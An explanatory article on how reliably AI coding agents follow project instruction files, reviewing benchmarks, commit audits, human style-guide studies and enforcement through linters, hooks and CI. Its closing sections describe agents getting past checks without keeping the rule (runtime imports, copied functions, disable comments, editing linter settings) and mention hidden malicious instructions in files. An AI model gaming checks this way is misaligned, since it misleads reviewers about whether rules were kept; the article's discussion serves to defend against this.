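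A larger context window postpones compaction, but models can recall its contents less accurately as it fills. Several recent Claude models can take in a million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). In a second experiment, Eliav asked models about facts in an invented reference work. Claude Sonnet 5 answered almost every question correctly with up to 64,000 tokens of text, but only 67–87% with 512,000, depending on the format. The experiment tested recall rather than rule-following, but models may also become less reliable at following an instruction given at the start of a very long session.

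### What people learn that agents don't

After six months of reading a project's code and responding to reviews, a programmer seldom needs to check its style guide. Writing more functions is unlikely to make them forget a naming convention and may well reinforce it. An agent does not retain this kind of practice between sessions.

Lopopolo compares the agent to a new colleague. If a team settles a design question in a chat channel, someone who joins three months later won't know about it at first but will eventually catch up. The agent won't know about it unless the decision is in the repository.

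Claude Code's auto memory, which is on by default, partly makes up for this. The model saves notes on corrections and preferences, and the harness loads an index of them into every later session. According to Anthropic, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever is shorter. The notes also stay on one computer, so one developer's corrections don't reach colleagues' agents.

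Unlike a programmer's habits, the notes also take up space in the context window.

### Larger codebases

McMillan repeated part of the experiment on Umami, a web analytics program with 663 TypeScript files. With the same instruction file, Sonnet 4.6 marked 56.7% of functions there, compared with 67.7% in the small template. The 11-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but a comparison of two codebases can't show that size caused it. Umami also differs in structure and purpose, and the same tasks may have been harder there.

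A program with 663 files is small by the standards of a large company. Lopopolo's million-line codebase is closer to that scale, and Anthropic has a guide for repositories with several million lines. Neither source gives a compliance rate, but their experience and advice suggest why rules might be harder to keep in a large codebase.

One reason is that the agent has more to read. Anthropic says that in a large repository, unrelated instructions and files can fill the context window and make Claude perform worse. Suppose the parcel-tracking service moves into its company's monorepo, a single repository of forty services. A developer who starts Claude Code at the root and asks for a change that affects six services may load six teams' instruction files in one session. Starting in the parcel service's folder loads only the company-wide rules and that team's.

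Skills can have a similar problem. The model chooses a skill by its name and description, but a session at the root of a monorepo can accumulate hundreds of skills, and Claude Code then leaves out some descriptions to save space. The parcel team's instructions for adding a courier company would still be available, but without their description the model might not select them when they apply. Anthropic recommends short descriptions that begin with the words a developer would use in a request.

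Existing code also becomes a less reliable guide. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and that the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. An old codebase may contain three generations of error handling, only one of which is still correct, and an agent that opens the wrong file can find examples that contradict the instructions.

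To reduce unnecessary reading, Anthropic suggests excluding other teams' instruction files and blocking access to generated code. It also recommends connecting the agent to a language server, a program that finds where each function is defined and used, so the agent doesn't have to search through whole files.

Changes that affect several packages are the hardest case. Anthropic advises giving the agent the whole change in one session, so that it makes consistent decisions about the shared code and everything that depends on it. But this makes the session longer, and McMillan's results suggest that compliance may fall as the agent writes more functions. Splitting the work would keep each session short, but different sessions might solve the same problem differently. A reasonable compromise is to have the agent first write a detailed plan to a file, including the rules that apply, and then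 carry it out one package at a time, starting a new session for each package by reading the plan.

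## Testing and auditing whether the rules are kept

A team can check whether agents keep its rules by running a controlled test or by auditing the changes that agents have already made to the project. In a controlled test, the team gives an agent the same tasks with and without a rule, which measures how much difference the rule makes, but only on the tasks the team picked. An audit covers real work, but the team can't see what the agents would have done without the rule.

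### Running the same tasks with and without a rule

Suppose the parcel-tracking team wants to know whether its ban on importing from "web" into "core" is working. It runs 50 coding tasks with the ban in the instruction file, and the agent keeps the rule in 45 of them. The team then deletes only that line and reruns the tasks. This time the agent keeps the rule in 41, perhaps because it copies the structure of the existing code. Compliance was 90% with the line and 82% without it, so the line added only 8 percentage points.

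The rule to run "make test" instead of "npm test" could also reach 90% compliance with the line in the file. But an agent that hasn't seen this rule will nearly always run "npm test", so the team might count 45 compliant runs out of 50 with the line and 2 out of 50 without it. The line would then account for 86 of the 90 percentage points.

Eight points may still be worth one line of text, since violations fell from nine to five. But 50 runs of each kind are too few to show that the fall is real. The standard error of the difference is

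√(0.90 × 0.10 / 50 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 50) ≈ 0.069

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −5.5 to +21.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, the team would need roughly 290 runs with the rule and 290 without it. For "make test", ten of each would be plenty.

This calculation treats every run as independent. Comparing the two results for each task can make the test more sensitive. Running a handful of tasks many times reduces its sensitivity, because runs of the same task tend to be similar.

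Few teams will run an agent 580 times to test one line. With a small trial, they can still find the rules that make a large difference and the rules that agents break whether or not they are in the file. They can compare two wordings of a rule in the same way. Wording made a large difference for some models in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues.

The team should use the same model and harness version throughout and start every run in a new session. It should also clear Claude Code's auto memory, since a note from an earlier correction could reintroduce the deleted rule.

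### Rules that agents would have kept anyway

In the main part of their benchmark, Huang and colleagues withheld rules to find out which ones agents would follow without being told. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with several requests in a row and 25 to 35 rules. They based many of the rules on public instruction files and contributor guides, and spread the rules over the same five parts of the agent's input they had used in their smaller experiment on conflicting rules. Each model did every task three times, for 2,160 runs in all.

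A rule received a verdict only if the task gave the agent a chance to keep or break it. That left 256 different rules and 37,616 clear verdicts. When each rule was counted once per run, compliance ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Across all models, agents kept 79.1% of the rules in instruction files.

To learn what agents do by default, the researchers ran nine models on tasks with the rule left out. They labelled a rule "against-prior" if at least five of the nine went against it. All 12 models in the main test scored lower on these rules than overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. The table shows five of these models.

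| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 points |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 points |

Claude Opus 4.7 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by more than three points overall but by only 0.1 points on against-prior rules. These results would give a team that mostly needs its agent to do unusual things little reason to prefer Opus.

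The differences in the table understate how much defaults matter, because the overall rate includes the against-prior rules, which supplied just over half of the verdicts. Averaged over the 12 models, compliance was about 72% for against-prior rules, which implies about 84% for all the others, a gap of about 12 points.

Unlike the parcel team's test, even this result doesn't measure how much the rules changed compliance, because Huang and colleagues used the runs without rules to sort the rules and didn't subtract one compliance rate from the other. Up to four of the nine models may have followed an "against-prior" rule without being given it. Also, only 44.1% of the against-prior verdicts concern rules labeled using those runs. Most of the remaining labels came from the researchers' earlier judgments.

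An AI judge, GPT-5.2, contributed to most of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 re-judged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 verdicts that both could decide. Human reviewers agreed with 69.0% of 919 verdicts from an earlier version of the automatic scoring. The exact compliance rates are therefore uncertain.

The evidence for the against-prior gap is stronger. Ordinary programs decided 5,013 of the verdicts without a judge, and on those verdicts too, all 12 models did worse on against-prior rules, by 13.1 points on average. The ranking of the models is less reliable. For the same model and task, compliance varied by an average of 15.6 points between the three attempts, which is more than the 13.7 points between the best model and the worst, so a team that tries two models once on a single task learns very little about which one follows rules better.

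### Keeping every rule in a task

In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) also measured how often an agent completes a task without breaking any rule. They tested eight models on 217 tasks in three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. They recorded each run in full, including the commands, so they could check how the agent worked as well as what it produced.

To write the checks, the researchers had an agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then turned the instructions that appeared in those runs into yes-or-no questions, which people reviewed with help from a model. The average task had 33 checks. Three AI judges scored every run, and the researchers averaged their scores.

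The models passed 79.8% to 85.6% of the checks in an average task, but passed every applicable check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was about six points ahead of Doubao-Seed-1.8 in the average share of checks passed, but was almost three times as likely to finish a task without a violation.

Most of the checks behind these low rates concerned other things, such as the system prompt, the user's request and the correct use of tools, so the rates don't mean that agents ignore instruction files. In Kilo and Droid, the models passed 89–99% of the checks that came from AGENTS.md. They passed all of a task's AGENTS.md checks in 64–98% of cases, depending on the model and harness. But Ding and colleagues built only 25 tasks mainly around AGENTS.md, and they chose rules that were clearly either kept or broken, such as naming conventions. They never ran the tasks without the rules,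 so some of this success may be the models' default behaviour.

Most models completed fewer tasks without a violation as the number of turns grew, which fits the decline McMillan found within sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception. When Ding and colleagues gave four of the models a list of the checks they had failed and let them try again, the share of flawless tasks rose by 7 to 17 percentage points.

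In 32 extra tasks, Ding and colleagues planted a single contradiction between two sources of instructions. When the user's request contradicted the instruction file, agents followed the request in 67–96% of cases, depending on the model. In the earlier conflict pilot by Huang and colleagues, agents had followed the two equally often. Both experiments used only a few conflicts, so the choice of conflicts may explain the difference. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an agent gives equal weight to a project's file and its user's requests.

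### Turning instructions into an audit

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, audited commits that agents had made in real projects. They worked in five steps:

1. **Match files with commits.** They took instruction files from the collection by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, and commits from a large dataset of agents' work. They linked each commit to the version of the file in force at the time, and kept only commits with strong evidence that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex had written them. This gave them 621 file versions and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories.
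2. **Find instructions that leave evidence.** A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. It kept 6,552 that were explicit, asked for a concrete action and left a trace that someone could check.
3. **Write a checking script for each instruction.** Another model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair that kept the rule and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. They obtained scripts for 4,123 instructions.
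4. **Find the commits to which the instruction applied.** For 2,053 instructions there was at least one.
5. **Run the scripts.** This produced 18,594 verdicts. The researchers worked out a compliance rate for each instruction and then averaged those rates.

The audit therefore reached a verdict on only 13.8% of the original candidates. Many instructions dropped out in step 2 because they concern how the agent works rather than what it produces. "Run the linter" is clear, but nothing in a commit shows whether the agent did it. Rules on building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit, actionable instructions, but only 2.9% of those that left a trace. To check such rules, a team needs a log of the agent's commands, like the one Ding and colleagues had.

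Step 4 matters because many scripts look for a violation and return "kept" if they find none, even when the rule doesn't apply. Suppose the parcel team audits 100 agent commits for forbidden imports. Only 20 of them touch "core", and 5 of those contain a forbidden import. A script that checks every commit reports 95% compliance because it counts the 80 commits where the rule didn't apply. The agent kept the rule in 15 of the 20 commits where it did apply, or 75%.

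Of the scripts that Voria and colleagues accepted, 62.3% returned "kept" for a commit with no relevant files. To exclude such commits, the researchers looked at the file types in each script's invented examples. If the examples contained only Python files, the researchers ran the script only on commits that changed a Python file. This filter is still loose, because it would exclude a commit that only changed the parcel team's README, but not one that only changed code in "web".

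### What the audit found

The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either in every applicable commit (54.4%) or in none (37.3%). They followed the remaining 8.3% in some applicable commits.

A shortage of evidence may explain this split. The median instruction applied to three commits, and 540 instructions applied to only one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. Even three successes out of three are weak evidence, since an agent that follows a rule only 37% of the time would get that result about one time in twenty.

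However, the small number of commits per instruction can't explain the whole split. Voria and colleagues repeated the calculation using only instructions that applied to at least five commits, and 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had a 60% chance of following each instruction in each commit, independently of other commits, fewer than 9% of instructions would have been at either extreme.

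Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts by hand and found that 67 of them (71.3%) checked what the instruction asked for. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. For an instruction to give test files names "such as `user_test.py`", a faulty script might require that exact filename and fail every commit that lacks it. Other scripts were too lenient and returned "kept" when they had nothing to check.

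Scripts that are far too strict or far too lenient probably both exaggerate the split, because the strict ones will fail an instruction every time and the lenient ones will pass it every time. The scripts also examined whole files, not just the lines the agent had changed, so an old violation in a file could count against every later commit that touched it.

The average of 59.8% reported by Voria and colleagues could be too high or too low. They describe their figure for non-compliance as a minimum because lenient scripts can only make compliance look better. But they also found overly strict scripts, which make compliance look worse, and they say elsewhere that they can't work out the net effect.

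Comparisons between groups of instructions have the same problems. Agents followed instructions on implementation details more often than those on testing (63.6% against 49.2%), and the difference held when the researchers excluded instructions with little evidence. Compliance with rules on the development process, such as how to format commits, averaged 34.0%, but this lower rate was not statistically significant after the same exclusion.

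Copilot's commits complied more often than Claude Code's (66.0% against 52.2%), and this difference also held. But projects using the two tools had asked for different things, so the difference doesn't show that Copilot follows instructions more reliably. The instruction files come from a collection published in 2025, so most teams have probably since replaced the agents behind these results.

The audit also has no comparison without the instruction file, and agents would probably have followed some of the instructions they always kept anyway. Even with these caveats, the study is the best evidence here on everyday work, and it makes it unlikely that agents follow nearly all the checkable rules in real instruction files.

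### Why averages mislead

Suppose 20 rules apply to every change and an agent follows each one 90% of the time. If violations are independent, the agent will follow all 20 in only about 12% of changes (0.9²⁰). But violations may not be independent, so two agents with the same 90% average can differ widely in how often they follow every rule.

| How the violations are distributed | Average compliance | Changes that keep all 20 rules |
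|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 12% |
| The agent always breaks the same two rules | 90% | 0% |
| The agent breaks every rule in a tenth of changes | 90% | 90% |

*OctoBench* shows that the assumption of independence can be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of the checks in an average task. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all 33 checks in fewer than 1% of tasks. Not every check applied in every run, but even with only 16 checks the figure would be about 8%. The model actually passed every check in 28.1% of tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated in some tasks or on some checks.

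Voria's audit suggests that real instruction files have many rules that agents always break, though some of these apparent failures come from faulty scripts. When a file has such rules, the formula makes the agent look better than it is, because any change they apply to will contain a violation, however high the average compliance is.

It also means that a reviewer can learn little about the other rules by checking a few. A reviewer who picked three of the audited instructions at random would have about a one-in-four chance of missing every instruction that the agents never kept.

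A team should therefore report a separate compliance rate for each rule, with the number of cases it is based on, and the share of changes that followed every applicable rule. These figures help the team choose a remedy. If two rules account for most of the violations, the team can reword them or enforce them some other way. If a few sessions account for most of the violations, the team should look for a common cause, such as extreme length or an instruction file that the harness failed to load.

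### How well people keep style guides

Judging agents against perfect compliance would be unfair, because people don't achieve it either. In *The Adherence of Open Source Java Programmers to Standard Coding Practices*, Elish and Offutt (2002) used two analysis tools to check 100 classes by different programmers against 16 common practices. (A class is a unit of Java code that groups data with the functions that use it.)

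Only 4% of the classes had no violations. The average class broke 2.6 of the 16 practices, and 90% broke four or fewer. Formatting was the weakest area. Only 12% of classes both kept lines to 80 characters and avoided tabs. Larger classes broke more practices.

These figures resemble the ones from *OctoBench*, with a high average and few perfect results. The average class avoided violating about 84% of the practices. But Elish and Offutt counted a practice as broken if a class violated it even once, which is a strict standard for a file of several hundred lines. They also counted a class as following a practice if it had no opportunity to break it, which is lenient. Their tools could not tell which conventions a programmer meant to follow, and the researchers warn that some apparent naming violations may come from people following a different convention.

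In *Maintainability and Source Code Conventions*, Smit, Gergel and colleagues partly avoided that problem by measuring projects against their own rules. They checked every relevant revision of several large Java projects and counted violations per line of code. Projects such as Ant, a tool for building software, had settings for an automatic style checker, but the developers of Derby, a database, had never agreed on a common standard.

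Smit and colleagues found that automatic checkers appeared to help projects keep their conventions. Some developers cleaned up violations shortly before a release, and some common conventions were consistently broken across the projects. They also cite earlier research in which programmers understood why conventions mattered but stopped following them when they had to finish quickly.

In the largest recent study, *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices*, Kupari, Giacaman and Terragni (2026) checked 1,036 popular Java projects against parts of Google's Java style guide. They counted a project as compliant in a category if it broke the rules in fewer than 5% of the relevant places, such as variable names for the variable-naming rule.

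By that standard, 59% of projects complied on variable names, 73% on method names and 97% on marking methods that replace an inherited one. Compliance hardly changed in 41 mature projects that the researchers followed for a year.

Kupari and colleagues also made a rough comparison of human developers' projects with and without a style guide. Sixteen projects named Google's guide in their documentation or had settings to enforce it, and 12 of these (75%) met the threshold for programming practices, compared with 66% of the projects that mentioned no coding standard. At the 66% rate, 10 or 11 of the 16 would have passed, so the difference is only one or two projects. Projects that adopt a guide may also have more careful developers. The study therefore provides little evidence that naming a style guide changes what people write.

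It is tempting to line up the results for people and agents, but each percentage answers a different question.

| Study | Whose code | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Agents | Applicable rules kept, counted once per run | 72–86% |
| Ding and colleagues | Agents | Tasks in which the agent passed every applicable check | 10–28% |
| Voria and colleagues | Agents | Applicable commits that kept an instruction, averaged over instructions | 60% |
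| Elish and Offutt | People | Classes that broke none of 16 practices | 4% |
| Kupari and colleagues | People | Projects below a 5% violation threshold for programming practices | 65–75% |

The result can depend heavily on whether violations are counted by line, class or session. A class with one long line in 300 fails Elish and Offutt's test for line length, but a project with the same proportion of long lines would easily pass a 5% threshold. Tsuchida and colleagues were similarly strict, scoring each session as all-or-nothing.

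The studies of people also used different rules, mostly general Java conventions that a programmer would pick up from other Java code, while many of the rules for agents were specific to a project or went against the model's defaults. Most of the programmers studied by Elish and Offutt and by Kupari and colleagues may never have agreed to follow the rules, whereas the agents had been instructed to follow theirs.

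Programmers had also often had a chance to correct the published code after a review or a linter warning, or during a pre-release clean-up, whereas in the two benchmarks the researchers scored an agent's work before anyone had reviewed it.

A fair comparison would run the same checking script on commits by people and agents doing similar tasks in the same project, before the commits are reviewed. None of these studies did that, so they can't show whether agents follow a project's rules better or worse than its human contributors do. The parcel team could start with its import rule by running the same script on the first version of every proposed change to "core" and recording whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

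## Enforcing rules with tools and review

A script that counts forbidden imports in an audit can also prevent them if it runs while the agent is working or before anyone merges the change. Programmers have used tools to enforce style since the 1970s, and much of what they learned about which rules to automate and how to word warnings also applies to agents.

### How programmers came to enforce style

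Linters take their name from lint, a program written at Bell Labs for the C language. Johnson (1978), in *Lint, a C Program Checker*, explains that compilers had to be fast, so lint did the slower work of finding bugs and confusing constructions that the compilers accepted. *What sparked lint?*, a first-hand account on a Unix history mailing list, traces lint to a small check that function calls matched the function's definition. At one point lint also required system calls to use the definitions in shared header files, a rule that enforced a project convention more than it caught bugs.

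Some of lint's warnings were about style. For example, it flagged an outdated way of writing certain operators to get programmers to stop using it. But Johnson cautioned against giving too many warnings, because if too few of a tool's "might be a bug" messages turn out to be real bugs, programmers stop believing them and miss the important ones. Forty years later, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) listed false alarms among the reasons developers ignore such tools, along with warnings that don't lead to any action and tools that aren't part of the normal workflow.

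Formatters such as gofmt for Go and Black for Python later took over the layout of code. Schwartz writes in *Style Guides and Rules* that the question of line length "has stopped being interesting" at Google. Schwartz reports that, on average, tools format code considerably better than people do, although a person can usually lay out a matrix better. Formatters also let a style guide contain more rules, because nobody has to remember the ones a formatter applies.

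Google enforces formatting with a check before submission. If the formatter would change anything, the system rejects the submission and displays instructions for running the formatter.

### What was left for reviewers

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) measured how often reviewers still had to discuss style in 169 randomly chosen code reviews at Microsoft, which contained 1,093 discussion threads.

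| Subject of the feedback | Reviews that included it | Threads about it |
|---|---|---|
| Any coding convention | 38% | 18% |
| Naming | 24% | 9% |
| Formatting | 9% | 2% |

These figures measure the number of discussions, not the time spent on them, and a thread about a name may take only seconds to resolve. They also suggest that a formatter would have saved these reviewers little, since only about one in nine of the threads on conventions concerned formatting. Half concerned naming, and names are harder to check automatically. In one review, a colleague objected that the names "res" and "str" were too vague, and the author changed them to "queryResults" and "queryStrings". A linter can enforce a pattern of capitals but can't easily detect that "res" is a poor name.

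Allamanis and colleagues also read 1,000 commit messages from eight open-source projects and found that only 4% mentioned a change made to follow a convention. They suggest that developers correct many violations before review and that reviewers catch most of the rest. The comparison is rough because the two samples come from different projects and developers don't always mention these corrections in commit messages.

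Google has tried to reduce this work for reviewers with Tricorder, an analysis platform that examines more than 50,000 changes a day and puts its warnings next to the code under review. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even when the warning is correct. By this measure, the false-positive rate is just below 5%. Tricorder usually reports only on files or lines that the author has edited, so developers aren't shown old faults in working code. It offers a ready-made fix where possible, and authors apply about 3,000 of these a day.

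Google also requires someone certified in its conventions for the programming language to approve every change. Google's *Knowledge Sharing* describes this process, called "readability". It began when an early employee, Craig Silverstein, reviewed each new engineer's first major change line by line. Engineers now earn the certificate by submitting changes to a central group of reviewers until the reviewers have few comments, and can then give this approval for their own code. This approval is separate from a colleague's judgement that the code is correct and from the code owner's permission to change it.

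The process is slow and some engineers consider it bureaucratic. Google's own research found that certified authors get their changes reviewed and submitted faster, and that most people who complete the process find it worthwhile. In *Readability*, a mentor recalls needing well over an hour per change when starting out, about a minute per line. The mentor commented on architecture and the choice of libraries, not just on small faults the linter had missed.

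### What each kind of check guarantees

A team can apply the same sequence of checks to agents, from written advice to human review. Each one guarantees something different.

| Check | What the team can rely on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the instruction file | The model receives the rule, if the harness loads the file | The agent breaks the rule |
| Linter that the agent is told to run | An exact report each time it runs | The agent skips it or ignores the result |
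| Hook | The check runs at a set moment, whatever the model decides | The hook isn't active, or the agent makes the change in a way that doesn't trigger it |
| Required CI check | A change that fails can't merge | The result comes late, or the change also weakens the check |
| Review by a second model | Another model examines the change | It misses faults or objects to good code |
| Review by a person | Someone can judge cases that no rule foresaw | The reviewer is busy, tired or inconsistent |

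OpenAI recommends listing the lint and test commands in AGENTS.md so that Codex can check its own work. The list takes little effort to write, and the commands give the agent precise feedback. But the agent still has to run them, which GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever did in the study by Yang and colleagues.

According to Anthropic, Claude usually follows a written rule but may break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or because of malicious instructions hidden in a file it opens. A hook removes that uncertainty, so Anthropic recommends one for anything that should happen every time, and a hook or permission setting for anything that must never happen.

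What a hook can do depends on when it runs. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a command can stop it. One that runs after an edit can only report the fault, because the file has already changed. A third kind runs when the agent is about to finish and can keep it working until it has dealt with the error. Codex can similarly run a validator at the end of a turn.

Hooks also have weaknesses. In Claude Code, a hook attached to the editing tools won't run if the agent changes a file with a shell command. Codex runs most hooks only after someone has reviewed and trusted them, so adding one to the repository doesn't activate it for everyone. Some Claude Code hooks use a model to decide the verdict, so their results can vary even though they always run when triggered.

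CI doesn't depend on the harness, but its results come late, when an agent may have built a large change around a mistake. An agent might also edit the linter's settings in the same change, so a person should approve any change to the checks.

A model reviewing code can apply rules that no linter can, such as a ban on misleading names. OpenAI says that Codex reviews every proposed change at the company. On the team that had Codex write an entire product, agents review one another's work until every reviewing agent approves it, and Lopopolo reports that human review is optional. Neither account includes a figure for how many faults the reviewing agents miss. The reviewer may also overlook the same kinds of faults as the agent that wrote the code, particularly if both use the same model.

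Lopopolo's team also lets changes merge with few blocking checks. Its agents produce code much faster than people can review it, so fixing a mistake later slows the team less than waiting. Lopopolo says this approach would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes more slowly. It would also be a poor choice for any rule that protects customers' data.

### OpenAI's linters and their error messages

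The same team divides each part of its product into layers, from basic data types at the bottom to the user interface at the top, and a layer may depend only on those below it. Services that every part needs, such as login, must come in through a single interface. Custom linters and tests enforce these rules. Other linters enforce naming conventions, limits on file size and a standard format for logs. Codex wrote the linters as well as the product.

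Because the linters are custom, the team also uses their error messages to tell the agent how to fix each fault. When documentation fails to prevent a mistake, the team turns the rule into code.

The message has several advantages over a rule that the agent read at the start. It names the file and line, so the agent doesn't have to notice that the rule applies. It also arrives close to when the agent can act on it, instead of thousands of lines earlier. And because it takes up context only when it is triggered, the team can keep a hundred such messages, each with a longer explanation than would fit in AGENTS.md.

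This explanation fits two earlier results, in which agents did better after receiving a single correction or a list of the checks they had failed. Those agents also got another attempt, so the timing of the message can't account for all of the improvement.

The wording of a check's message can matter a lot to people. One of Google's Java checks flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a function that fills in placeholders in text. Developers complained every week that the check was wrong, because they had as many placeholders as arguments. But the function accepted only the placeholder "%s", and they had used others. The complaints stopped after Google added this explanation to the message.

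A late message can't replace the written rule altogether, which is why the parcel-tracking team also keeps its import rule in the instruction file.

Lopopolo gives no before-and-after figures for the linters or the shorter AGENTS.md. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering – first thoughts* (2026) that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also finds too little in the account about how the team verifies that the product works, which is a separate question from whether the code keeps its structure.

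### One rule from sentence to hook

The parcel-tracking team can enforce its import rule in four stages. It begins with a sentence in AGENTS.md:

> Code in core must not import from web.

The service is written in JavaScript, so the team next turns to ESLint, a common linter for that language. ESLint has a setting that forbids chosen imports and accepts a custom message. The team applies it to every file in "core" and writes this message:

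> Code in core must not import from web, because the nightly courier job runs core without a web server. If core needs a function from web, move it to core/shared and import it from there in both places. If core needs data from a request, have the handler pass it in as an argument. Do not copy the function or disable this rule. If neither repair works, stop and explain why.

ESLint adds the file, line and name of the forbidden import. The reason helps the agent choose a repair that will still work at night, when no web server is running. The two repairs cover the usual causes, and the next sentence rules out the easiest ways to silence the linter without fixing the problem. The last sentence gives the agent an acceptable alternative if the rule doesn't fit.

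The third stage is a hook, so that the linter runs whether or not the agent remembers it. In Claude Code's settings file, the team asks for a script to run after each use of the editing tools:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Write|Edit",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "\"$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR\"/scripts/check-core.sh"
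          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Claude Code passes the script a description of the edit, including the path of the file. The script runs ESLint if the file is in "core":

```bash
#!/bin/bash
file=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path')
case "$file" in
  */core/*) npx eslint "$file" >&2 || exit 2 ;;
esac
```

The "exit 2" is easy to get wrong. A program reports success or failure with a number, and ESLint uses 1 when it finds an error. But Claude Code blocks on 2 and not on 1, which *Claude Code Hooks Explained* (2026) calls the biggest trap in the system. If the hook ran ESLint directly, ESLint would find the forbidden import, but Claude Code wouldn't treat it as a blocking error. The script therefore turns any failure into a 2 and sends ESLint's report to the error output, which Claude Code passes to the model.

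The team should test the hook by asking an agent to add a forbidden import and then a permitted one. Running the linter after every edit suits this rule because a forbidden import is wrong as soon as it appears. Checking for unused variables after every edit would cause false alarms, since an agent often creates a variable in one edit and uses it in the next. That check should run when the agent is about to finish.

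Finally, the team makes the same ESLint command a required check in CI. This catches forbidden imports added by people, by other harnesses, or by shell commands that didn't trigger the hook. A reviewer no longer has to look for them and can consider whether the function the agent moved belongs in "core/shared".

### ContextCov: turning AGENTS.md into checks

Writing a check by hand for every rule takes time. Reshabh Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that generates the checks from the instruction file. It works in four steps:

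1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" then becomes a rule about backend tests only.
2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense by itself, and sorts it by what it governs: commands, source code, the structure of the project, or a design principle that takes judgement.
3. A coding agent writes a small program to check each rule in the first three groups. For design principles, it writes instructions for a model that will act as judge. Developers can read and edit all of the checks.
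4. During a session, the system intercepts commands and blocks forbidden ones before they run. It also checks the code and the imports between files, and returns any violations to the agent. The judge's verdicts are only warnings.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bugs from 12 Python projects. These projects had no suitable instruction files, so a language model wrote an AGENTS.md for each one from its contributor documentation, linter settings and CI configuration. GPT-5.2 worked on each bug in the OpenCode harness once under each of three conditions, always with the AGENTS.md in its context. It got no feedback on the rules in the first condition, reviews of its patch from Claude Opus 4.5 in the second, and ContextCov's error messages in the third. Both kinds of feedback stopped after at most five rounds.

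| Condition | Patches with no violations | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| AGENTS.md and a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| AGENTS.md and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The gain of 21 percentage points is real, but it comes partly from the study's design, because Sharma scored the patches with the same ContextCov checks whose error messages the agent had used to correct them. The result shows that an agent can usually satisfy a check when it receives the error messages, but not that compliance with what the projects' maintainers wanted rose by 21 points.

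How close those two things are depends on the quality of the checks. When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, they flagged 5,435 possible violations. Human reviewers examined 384 of these and found 82.8% correct, so about one in six was a false positive. Sharma gives no figure for violations the checks missed. The rules were also unusually easy to check, because many came from linter and CI settings.

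The low score for the reviewing model is doubtful. For this condition, Sharma reports that the checks found 151 of 300 patches clean, with an average of 1.01 violations, and gives the same two figures for Claude's own verdict on those patches. In the other conditions, Claude judged only about 30% of patches clean, far fewer than the checks did. The 50.3% may therefore be Claude's score, mistakenly reported as the result of the checks. Until someone clears this up, the score is poor evidence that review by a second model makes compliance worse.

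Enforcing the rules didn't reduce the number of bugs the agent fixed. With ContextCov, it fixed 22 bugs that it had failed to fix with the file alone, and failed on 9 that it had fixed without ContextCov. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but not after a strict correction for the study's three comparisons. The extra rounds may also have contributed to the improvement. They raised the average run from 328 to 422 seconds.

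Even after five rounds of feedback, 35 of the 300 patches broke a rule. All the violations were in the source code, and none involved forbidden commands or the structure of the project. A team that wants no violations still needs a required check in CI.

### What checks miss

Voria's audit found that many instructions leave nothing in the finished code for a tool to check. Style guides are much easier to check with tools. In 2018, some of Google's C++ specialists informally estimated that tools could verify about 90% of the rules in the company's C++ guide. Most of those rules concern the code itself, whereas instruction files also cover how the agent works.

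Hooks can capture some of the information an audit misses, because they run as the agent issues commands. A hook could record each run of "make test" and block a commit if the code has changed since the last run.

A harder problem is that an agent can pass a check without following the rule. ESLint's import setting covers ordinary imports but not those made while a program is running, so an agent could pass by replacing the first kind with the second. It could also copy the function into "core", or add a comment that turns the rule off for that line. None of these studies measured how often agents do this, but some projects evidently expect similar behaviour, since their instruction files forbid agents to skip or weaken tests.

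The team can block the obvious workarounds with a second check that rejects comments disabling the linter. The team can't foresee every workaround, so somebody should occasionally read code that has passed. A frequent workaround may also point to a bad rule. Google reconsiders a rule when its engineers work to get around it, and a team could do the same when agents keep failing a check in the same way.

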